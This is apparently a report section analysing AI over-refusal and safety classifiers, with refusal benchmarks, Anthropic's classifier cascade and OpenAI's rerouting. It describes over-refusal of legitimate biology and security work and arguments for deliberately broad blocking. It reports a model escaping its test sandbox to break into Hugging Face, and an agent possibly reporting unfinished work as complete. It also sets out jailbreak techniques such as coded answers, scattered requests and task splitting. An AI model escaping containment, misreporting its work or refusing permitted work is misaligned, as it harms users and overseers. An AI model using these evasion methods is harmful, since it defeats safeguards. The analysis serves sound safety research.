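The correlation of −0.032 suggests that over-refusal does not improve safety. Al Hasan and Biswas call the two errors "effectively orthogonal", which is a stronger conclusion than their data support.

Airavata strongly affects the correlation because its over-refusal rate is nearly four times the next highest. Recalculating from the published results without it gives about −0.4, so models with more over-refusal tended to give fewer harmful answers. With only 20 models left, a correlation of that size could still be due to chance. The judges' disagreement about harmful answers may also have weakened the correlation, since noise in a measurement tends to pull correlations towards zero.

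Other studies differ on how closely refusing harmful requests is related to refusing harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.878 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal. Wintermute and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between refusals of routine biology tasks and refusals of hazardous ones. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which had 72 models direct a medical robot, found almost no relation (−0.099) between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones.

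Even if the true correlation across models were zero, a particular model might still be unable to refuse fewer harmless prompts without answering more harmful ones. Suppose a weak model can either refuse 20% of harmless prompts and answer 5% of harmful ones, or refuse 10% and answer 10%. A better model can either refuse 4% and answer 1%, or refuse 2% and answer 2%. Each model faces a trade-off, but the better one makes fewer errors of both kinds. In a survey of many models, such differences in quality can hide the trade-off within each. Google's cyberattack probe, described in the previous section, shows the trade-off within one system, since it missed more attacks when it flagged fewer ordinary prompts.

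The best evidence comes from changing one model and testing it again. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* while investigating why safety training produces over-refusal. Training changes a model's weights a little at a time. For each example, a gradient determines the direction to change the weights to make the desired reply more likely. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from harmful prompts closely resemble each other, so their effects accumulate along a few directions.

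These changes also affect harmless prompts that look similar. For such a prompt, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. After one small training step on harmful examples, m changes by approximately

Δm ≈ η (g_refuse − g_help) · ḡ,

where η is the step size, ḡ is the average gradient from the harmful examples, and g_refuse and g_help are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse or answer the harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues found that ḡ overlaps more with g_refuse. Each step therefore tends to push the harmless prompt towards refusal, even if every label in the training data is correct.

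Their remedy, GOAL, also trains on harmless lookalikes, but first removes the part of the lookalikes' gradients that lies along the main harmful directions. It also trains the model to make its representations of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes more distinct. The table compares GOAL with the original models and with ACTOR, an earlier training method.

| Model | Version | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe replies on four harmful sets |
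|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 62.3% | 97.5% |
| | ACTOR | 70.7% | 95.9% |
| | GOAL | 70.1% | 98.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 26.5% | 99.8% |
| | ACTOR | 74.9% | 97.7% |
| | GOAL | 77.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Original | 20.0% | 99.8% |
| | ACTOR | 64.0% | 99.6% |
| | GOAL | 73.0% | 99.8% |

On Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B, GOAL reduced over-refusal with no measured loss of safety. On Llama-2-7B, unsafe replies rose about sevenfold, from about 0.2% to 1.4%. For a catastrophic kind of misuse, that increase might matter more than the gain in helpfulness, even though it looks small by comparison. All six methods Chen and colleagues tried on this model lowered the same safety score. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to the systems companies deploy now.

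Letting a model reason before it answers helps somewhat. But Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that the reasoning often confirms a decision the model already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models. The models seldom explored a harmful line of thought, and when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar then trained a small model with separate rewards for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. It had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size they compared.

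The commercial models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused a third of RefusalBench's benign prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused 77%. All three versions refused every dual-use and blatantly dangerous prompt. Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression because it burdened legitimate users more without detecting anything new. Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the benign prompts and still refused all the dangerous ones, although two of the three judges had changed by then.

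This is good but inconclusive evidence of waste. A model that already refuses 100% of the dangerous prompts can't improve on them, and RefusalBench doesn't test disguised attacks, so the extra refusals might have been a safety margin that stopped some jailbreaks. They also may not reflect a change in the model's own judgement. Weidener and colleagues found the same reason, a safety policy, behind 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models, which suggests a filter with a few standard replies.

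Better training can reduce both refusals of safe requests and compliance with harmful ones, while loosening an existing safeguard usually reduces the first but increases the second. An operator that must act today may only be able to move a threshold, but with several months it can train a better model or classifier.

### Who bears the cost

Over-refusal hinders biologists a lot, and some kinds of biology much more than others. On benign human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of RefusalBench's requests to predict a structure, 84% of those to design an enzyme, and every request to make a protein more stable. The pattern makes some sense, because enzyme design is closer to making something than structure prediction is, but it hinders people who do practical work the most. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author of the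 BioSecBench study, describes the daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

The evidence about clinicians is less direct. Zhang and colleagues' prompts are rewritten versions of harmful requests, not questions from doctors. In the medical-robot test, the average model refused 11.9% of harmless instructions and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. A nurse who has to repeat an instruction or do the task by hand loses time, but neither study measured the effect on patients.

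Some people run into refusals because of who they are. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts in the demographic test set overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. Al Hasan and Biswas reproduce a case in which the related Llama-3-8B refused a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. The extra caution also doesn't protect every group equally, since models were more likely to comply with attacks on disabled people than with racial or religious attacks.

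Over-refusal is a particular problem for security staff, because they need to study attacks to stop them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers with no usable detail as refusals. The rate was highest for some of the most urgent work, at 43.8% for making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malware, and was zero for reading logs.

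Explaining the purpose of a request made refusal more likely. Prompts in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other prompts. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some distrust is reasonable, because a model can't check such a claim and attackers often make it too. Verified access would let the operator check it.

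The same problem arose in a real incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* recounted in August that Hugging Face's main cloud-based model then refused to help investigate the break-in. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, delayed the company's response.

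In *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident"), Antipov (2026) cites Hugging Face's official review and writes that Claude Opus and Claude Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit almost like using it. Hugging Face's staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and used it to reconstruct the attack.

Neither account covers how long the delay was or whether it caused further damage. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to change models because its business involves working with open-weight ones. A hospital or a small company might have had no alternative ready. Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls the lost time a "safety penalty" that attackers avoid because they can choose a model that won't refuse them.

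That argument is strongest when unrestricted models are nearly as good as restricted ones, which Talos thinks is increasingly true. In the previous section's formula, a refusal then prevents a smaller share of the harm, because the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If the restricted model is much more capable, attackers lose something too, and the refusal is easier to justify.

### What refusal counts miss

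A refusal rate gives every refusal equal weight. Someone chatting with a model can rephrase a question, but an agent may be halfway through a long job when a filter stops it. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can end an entire protein-design process, including steps the model would not have refused. Campbell and colleagues worry that a security agent could fail silently and report its task as complete. In either case, a test that counts refused prompts would record one refusal but not the unfinished work.

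Weaker answers are another harm that is easy to miss. In RefusalBench, models outright refused 20% of benign prompts, and a further 18% of replies were evasive or incomplete. The effect of a refusal can also depend on the rest of the conversation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support and professionals in the field, criticises existing tests for usually looking at a single exchange. Such a test might count a safe change of subject as a good reply, even though it could feel like a rejection to someone in distress.

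Refusal rates measured on live traffic leave out people who have stopped using the model. If a biologist gives up after a week of refusals, the rate goes down, even though the safeguard has now left that person without the service altogether. The operator would see an improvement unless it also tracked which users had left.

Some of those users will go to models with weaker safeguards. Zhang and colleagues warn that patients may turn to less reliable sources of health information, though they didn't measure how many do. One of Talos's suggestions for security teams is a gateway that detects refusals and automatically sends the refused prompts to an unrestricted model the team controls.

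For a genuine security team, this could be a sensible way to keep working during an attack. But it moves the requests that the developer's safeguards flag as most dangerous to a place where the developer can't monitor them. If many customers did the same, over-refusal would also weaken the safeguards, because the developer would see fewer suspicious requests even though the underlying activity hadn't decreased.

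Talos also advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse them. Operators could measure refusals by profession and task, and record whether users finished what they had started. That would show whether the model barely works for a few groups even when the average refusal rate is low.

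## Classifiers that block requests and answers

A model's own safety training handles plainly worded requests fairly well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests run through the developer interface, without the extra safeguards used in live deployment. The model refused none of the sensitive but harmless prompts, and even under strict grading, only about 5% of its replies to harmful prompts gave help they shouldn't have. Safety training is less effective against jailbreaks. In tests from 2025, an earlier Claude model blocked only 14% of them on its own. Developers therefore add classifiers outside the model that can block a request or an answer regardless of what the model would have done.

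### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic's method, called Constitutional Classifiers, starts with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content the classifier should allow or block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers then have Claude write many prompts and answers of each kind, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They translate these into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.

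The researchers train the classifiers on this synthetic data. They add a fixed set of harmless queries written by a contractor, so that the classifiers learn not to block ordinary requests. Since the synthetic examples come from the rules, Anthropic can change what the classifiers block by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining.

The 2025 design used two classifiers. One scored the user's prompt, and the other scored the answer as the model generated it. If either score exceeded its threshold, the system blocked the exchange, which could cut off an answer partway through.

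Anthropic tested classifiers that block requests and answers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including some designed to get around classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary users rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

People did better than the synthetic attacks. Anthropic put a demo of the system online for a week in February 2025 and challenged the public to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody managed it in the first five days, but four people had answers to all eight by the end. One of them had a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked on all eight. An automatic grader made attacks easier by showing participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which someone making a real weapon would have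 to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in live use it could have updated them once attacks began to work.

### Judging the whole exchange

The next version came in January 2026, after Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the old one. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model answer in coded language, which looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The variation worried the researchers, because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

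They addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks each part of the answer in that context. A coded answer is much easier to recognise alongside the question that set up the code. However, a larger classifier had to read every answer, which raised the compute needed by 50%.

They reduced the computing time needed by using a cascade like the one in Google's cyberattack monitor, in which a small classifier screens everything and a larger one decides the suspicious cases. The small classifier can escalate harmless cases fairly often because these mistakes use some extra computing time but users never see them. In the final system, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If the first stage had refused requests instead of escalating them, users would have seen about 110 times as many refusals.

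That first stage is a linear probe. At each token (a short piece of text), it computes

p = σ(w · a + k),

where a is the list of the model's activations, w and k are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word shouldn't trigger it.

The probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange. An answer may begin harmlessly and turn dangerous later, and simple training would teach the probe to score the beginning as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. This weighting lets the probe score the beginning as harmless without penalty, and it penalizes confident false alarms heavily. False alarms matter to legitimate users because a single flag blocks the rest of the answer.

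For escalated exchanges, the final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and the larger classifier's score (45%). Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests, so the second stage also gives scientists some protection against being wrongly blocked.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

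| Design | Production queries refused | Compute, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8% | 0.00878 |
| Cascade with probe (final system) | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.00505 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. However, this system refuses slightly more queries than the two designs before it.

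The evidence that the newest design is more robust is weaker than it appears in the table, because the last column is based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. The people Anthropic paid to attack the systems found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the oldest design and one in 198,000 queries against the newest. If the two designs were equally robust and each query were an independent attempt, a result at least this favourable to the newest would still occur about 15% of the time. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed over the course of the testing.

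Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. That is encouraging, but attackers in the paid programme also found none for the two-stage cascade, and experts outside the programme later found one.

### What the refusal rates measure

The older design has two published refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%, from different versions. Anthropic measured the first in 2025 as the rise in refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, equal to 19 conversations. The rise was not statistically significant, so the true figure could have been close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% on a version they rebuilt. It guarded a newer model, its thresholds were set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, and they counted queries instead of conversations. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

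Anthropic's plain-language account describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused, which includes any harmful ones the system was right to stop. It is therefore not strictly a false-positive rate, but it does put a ceiling on one. With b as the base rate, t as the share of harmful queries caught and f as the false-positive rate, the refusal rate is

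r = bt + (1 − b)f.

If the classifier catches a larger share of harmful queries than of harmless ones, the false-positive rate f must be below r, so it was less than 0.05%.

When harmful queries are rare, the refusal rate is almost no guide to the share of them a classifier blocks. A filter that blocked one query in 2,000 at random would have a refusal rate of 0.05% but would miss nearly every attack.

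The 0.05% also comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. In live use, some blocked users would rephrase their question and trigger the classifier again, so the rate could be higher.

### The safety margin

Anthropic made Fable 5's biology block very wide, partly by including a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Attackers disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research, which lowers their scores towards those of harmless ones. To catch these disguised requests, an operator has to lower the threshold, which also blocks honest requests that look similar.

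Anthropic set out how this works for cybersecurity after Fable 5 returned to the market in July. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing exploits | Block it until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
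| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it, though some requests will be caught |

The margin consists mostly of the third category. Anthropic does not consider these requests very worrying, but it blocks many of them so that fewer high-risk requests get through. Under this policy, a request has to look clearly safe to be answered.

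One of the category boundaries depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding software flaws that no other widely available model could find, but it is willing to let Fable find the rest, because defenders need to fix them. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could be tricked into finding it before then would have been dangerous. Every scanner now detects it, so an attacker would gain nothing by tricking a model into finding it. On this reasoning, the block should cover fewer flaws as competing models improve, even if Fable and its classifiers stay the same.

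An operator can reduce the margin quickly by raising the threshold. Improving the classifier takes longer, but it can reduce the margin without increasing the number of misses.

### Narrowing Fable 5's filters

Anthropic took the slower route with biology. According to Anthropic, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. This produced the 85% cut in biology fallbacks that Anthropic measured in its August tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology benefited most, and clinicians could use Fable for more of their work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still could not be used for professional biology research or drug development.

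The August update dealt only with biology. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which had new cybersecurity safeguards but left the biology safeguards unchanged. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives.

Part of the change in cybersecurity was to allow more. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the version of a program that programmers write, for any user. It still won't look for them in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches users. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so this rule separates the two groups better than a ban on all searches for flaws would. It does block some researchers who have a legitimate reason to study a compiled program.

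The classifier also became less likely to interrupt secure coding, patching and responding to break-ins. It still fires more often than the classifier on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic deliberately chose to be overcautious with the stronger model.

### The case for starting broad

Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It later said that the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months.

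This argument is stronger because the filter passes blocked requests to another model instead of refusing outright. At launch, a biologist whose question triggered the filter got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, about what they would have had if Anthropic had held Fable back. Programmers, lawyers and everyone else got Fable, the better model. Compared with a delay, the broad filter made hardly anyone worse off, apart from people whose work it interrupted partway.

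A filter that starts out too broad is also easier to correct than one that starts out too narrow. Anthropic can later release information it blocked unnecessarily, but tightening the filter can't take back what someone has already learned about making a weapon.

The critics' evidence concerns how broad the filter was. 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026) ("Anthropic's strongest AI model Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions") describes a test by the technology site The Verge. Fable refused to describe a cell membrane or mitochondria, or to explain how mRNA vaccines work, what causes hay fever or how asthma drugs act. It sometimes answered "What is DNA?", and it briefly described the explosive TNT without giving instructions for making it. Opus 4.8 answered nearly all the questions Fable had refused.

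Blocking these questions can't have prevented much harm, since the answers are in school textbooks and the weaker model gave them anyway. For the same reason, it did little damage to someone who only wanted to know about hay fever. The damage was greater where Fable is much better than Opus 4.8, as in difficult clinical or research work, but a test of easy questions doesn't measure that damage.

Security staff had similar complaints. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable's filters rerouted his routine work on detecting and investigating attacks, according to an account on longform.social. Anthropic classes that kind of work as benign, so its classifiers were blocking requests it did not intend to block. That is harder to defend than deliberately blocking some harmless requests because they are close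 to dangerous biology.

Anthropic's comparison also leaves out a third option, launching with a filter that was still broad, but less so. The company says it couldn't yet separate dangerous biology from harmless biology reliably enough. That is plausible for a question about growing a virus, but much less plausible for one about hay fever. However, a list of permitted topics gives attackers something to imitate, and testing the list against attacks also takes time. Without knowing what narrower filters Anthropic tried before June, an outsider can't tell whether a few more days of work would have let the school questions through.

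On balance, the dates support Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5 before a narrower biology filter was ready. The model launched on 9 June and the narrower filter arrived on 7 August, so waiting for it would have delayed access for all users by about two months. Export controls took the model offline for part of that time, so the early launch gave users about 40 days of use. Anthropic narrowed the filter once it could, and it had a commercial reason to, since blocked customers complain and leave. That incentive is weaker for small groups. Virologists and toxicologists were still waiting for access to their subjects after the August update, which included no date for it.

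Launching first and adjusting later also leaves customers unsure what they are buying. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, argued in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that any score for Fable with its classifiers on may not stay accurate, because Anthropic can retune them at any time. A score with the classifiers off would apply to a model the public can't use. A laboratory choosing between models would need to know when the classifiers last changed and how often they trigger on its own kind of work.

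### What the narrowed filters miss

An 85% fall in biology fallbacks is good news only if the classifier still catches dangerous requests. Anthropic's announcement says the company verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no miss rate for the old classifier or the new one. The fallback figure alone doesn't show whether the new classifier is much better or much more lenient.

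Anthropic also published cybersecurity results for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in the company's test set. Against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls per task and return to an earlier point whenever it was blocked, Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, an automated attacker got useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. Together, these results make it unlikely that the cut in false positives greatly weakened protection. They don't rule out a small loss, because a near-perfect score on one test doesn't show how the classifier does on harder cases.

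A better threshold wouldn't catch a forbidden task that has been split into requests that are each allowed. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a working exploit from it alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into smaller requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Even a classifier that judged every exchange with Fable correctly would have let these requests through. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable's help. If so, the added harm is small, but that could change as the gap between Fable and other models grows.

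For biology, the best later evidence comes from a safety roadmap that Anthropic updated in October. The company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with people competing for rewards between April and September. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. It took one or two days, while the people took weeks or months.

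This helps Anthropic find and repair weaknesses before attackers do, but it also suggests that a capable attacker with a similar tool could find them quickly. The competition ran for a month after the August narrowing, but the published result doesn't separate the three generations, so it doesn't show whether the newest classifier was easier to beat. The October test compared the automated system with competitors for the rewards, not with the UK's AI Security Institute, so it leaves open the concern thezvi, a blogger, raised in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's own methods.

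Anthropic's September report on misuse offers some reassurance, because the only case it describes involving Fable or Mythos, Fable's less restricted counterpart, was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. But the report covers only selected cases that Anthropic detected, and Fable had been available for only part of the summer. The report would not include a request that got past the classifier and otherwise went unnoticed.

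Anthropic could settle much of this by running the June and August classifiers on the same hidden set of harmful biology requests and publishing the share each one missed. A breakdown by topic would show attackers where to try, but a single overall rate for each classifier would reveal far less and still let outsiders check whether the narrowing had kept the residual risk below an acceptable level.

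Even a low miss rate applies only to the traffic that the classifier checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The false-negative rate on those conversations was therefore effectively 100%, whatever threshold Anthropic had set.

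## What happens after a request is flagged

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published two scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers had flagged. It scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted all of those same questions as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

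The collateral harm from a monitor depends on both its false-positive rate and what the operator does with flagged requests. The operator can refuse the request, give a partial answer, hand the request to a weaker model, weaken the answer without telling the user, or restrict the whole account.

### Refusals and partial answers

A refusal gives an honest user no help, and a dishonest user can avoid one by wording the request carefully. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that ask for the same electrical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the compound.

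Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to judge the safety of their own answers instead of the user's apparent intent. A model trained this way answers harmless requests directly. If the full answer would be too dangerous, it gives what they call a safe-completion, a general answer without the operational detail. If even that would be unsafe, it declines, explains why and suggests alternatives.

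During training, each answer earns a reward of

r = h · s,

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 and s = 0.3, while a general answer has h = 0.5 and s = 1. The general answer earns 0.5 and the full one 0.3, so training favours the general one. If the grader thought the violation milder and set s at 0.6, the full answer would win. The method therefore depends on how harshly the grader scores borderline answers.

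OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy ruled out anything close to advice or instructions. The new test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the user states a harmful aim, the model should refuse even information it would otherwise give.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on malicious ones. In this test and a comparison of o3 with GPT-5, the new training made the remaining failures less severe and the answers more helpful. This is good evidence that partial answers needn't reduce safety in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about determined attackers, who could collect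 several permitted overviews and work out the rest.

An honest user loses more when the missing detail is central to their question. GPT-5 answered the firework question by pointing to safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet and offering a circuit model without numbers. A licensed technician could continue from there, though more slowly, but a user who wanted only the numbers got little more than a refusal.

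OpenAI built safe-completions into GPT-5 and has kept using them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the coding model answers low-risk security questions fully and switches to a safe-completion for high-risk dual-use ones. On one biology test, the model refused or gave a partial answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.2-Thinking. OpenAI reports refusals and partial answers as a single figure, so outsiders can't tell how many of those replies were useful.

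*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's internal activations so that it declines the same requests but explains why and offers constructive alternatives. This makes refusals less frustrating, but someone whose request was wrongly refused still doesn't get an answer.

### Fallback to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. An honest user is worse off only to the extent that Opus 4.8's answer is worse than Fable 5's would have been.

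By Anthropic's figure, more than 95% of sessions have no fallback, but fallbacks could still heavily disrupt work in one field. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and 90% of theirs fell back, they would add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall fallback rate.

In independent tests, Fable's fallbacks and refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable fell back on about 8% of tasks in a broad index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. In Vals AI's tests, it refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's overall Vals score by only 0.22 percentage points, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its GPQA Diamond score by 37.6 points.

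That 37.6-point difference comes from questions that the classifiers flagged and Opus 4.8, as the fallback, then answered correctly. The classifiers therefore flagged at least 37.6% of the test questions.

Fallback does more damage in long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with software tools, the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, and Opus sometimes took over partway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while Opus passed 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over some or all of the work. Those tasks were different from the ones Fable did alone and may have been harder, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of switching.

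What happens after a request is flagged also depends on how the customer reaches the model. Developers who build on Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) got a refusal by default and had to turn on fallback to another model themselves. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the notice of a switch appeared in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Users could easily miss it there, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

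### OpenAI's rerouting of security requests

OpenAI introduced a similar fallback with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. A fast classifier picks out content related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then checks whether it is harmful or high-risk dual-use. OpenAI sends some of the high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

OpenAI reported that, on a set of deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. Precision was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for answers, so about three in four of the answers it flagged were not dangerous. OpenAI said it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous exchanges.

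These figures don't apply to live traffic. OpenAI built the test from borderline cases and from jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so ordinary requests should be easier to classify. But dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary use, which lowers precision. Testers whom OpenAI asked to look for gaps found 132 confirmed misses by the monitor in 2,151 hours, and the UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

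At first, some users found out about the rerouting only by investigating. In *Ask HN* (2026), a customer who noticed slower and worse replies on 12 February posted a log showing that GPT-5.2 had answered. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted a message about plans to add notifications to all Codex products.

Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that there was a notice by April. Vaughan collected complaints from developers whose work on login systems, cookies or network protocols had triggered the classifier, and from one who had only been reorganising a user interface. The complaints show what kind of work triggers the classifier, but not how common such errors are. Repeated flags could also lead OpenAI to reroute all requests on the account, including those unrelated to security.

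With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began delaying answers to flagged requests instead of giving worse ones. The user can wait while an automated system runs more checks, or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI says this control will not switch models without telling the user. If an account sends many requests that look risky, the system can run the checks on all its requests for a while, which can slow a developer's work for a whole day.

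### Weakening an answer in secret

The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage of Anthropic's system card that disclosed the safeguard.

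Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might not have equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's argument for secrecy. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly and released quickly, with very few false positives.

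The argument for hiding blocks from users has some merit. A user who sees each block can reword the request until it gets through, and an operator that expects this has to block similar harmless requests too. Hiding the blocks makes it harder for the user to tell which wording worked.

Even so, Anthropic gave up the hidden safeguard within about a day of the launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that API customers would be given a reason. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Making the safeguard visible therefore probably did make it somewhat less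 narrow.

A hidden false positive harms the person it affects more than a visible one does. Someone who sees a fallback notice can turn to another model, but someone who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it and could spend days looking for a fault in their own work. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly affects 100 exchanges in a million and a visible one affects 400. The hidden safeguard does more total harm if each of its mistakes does more than four times as much damage, which is easy to imagine when the weakened answer is part of an expensive training run.

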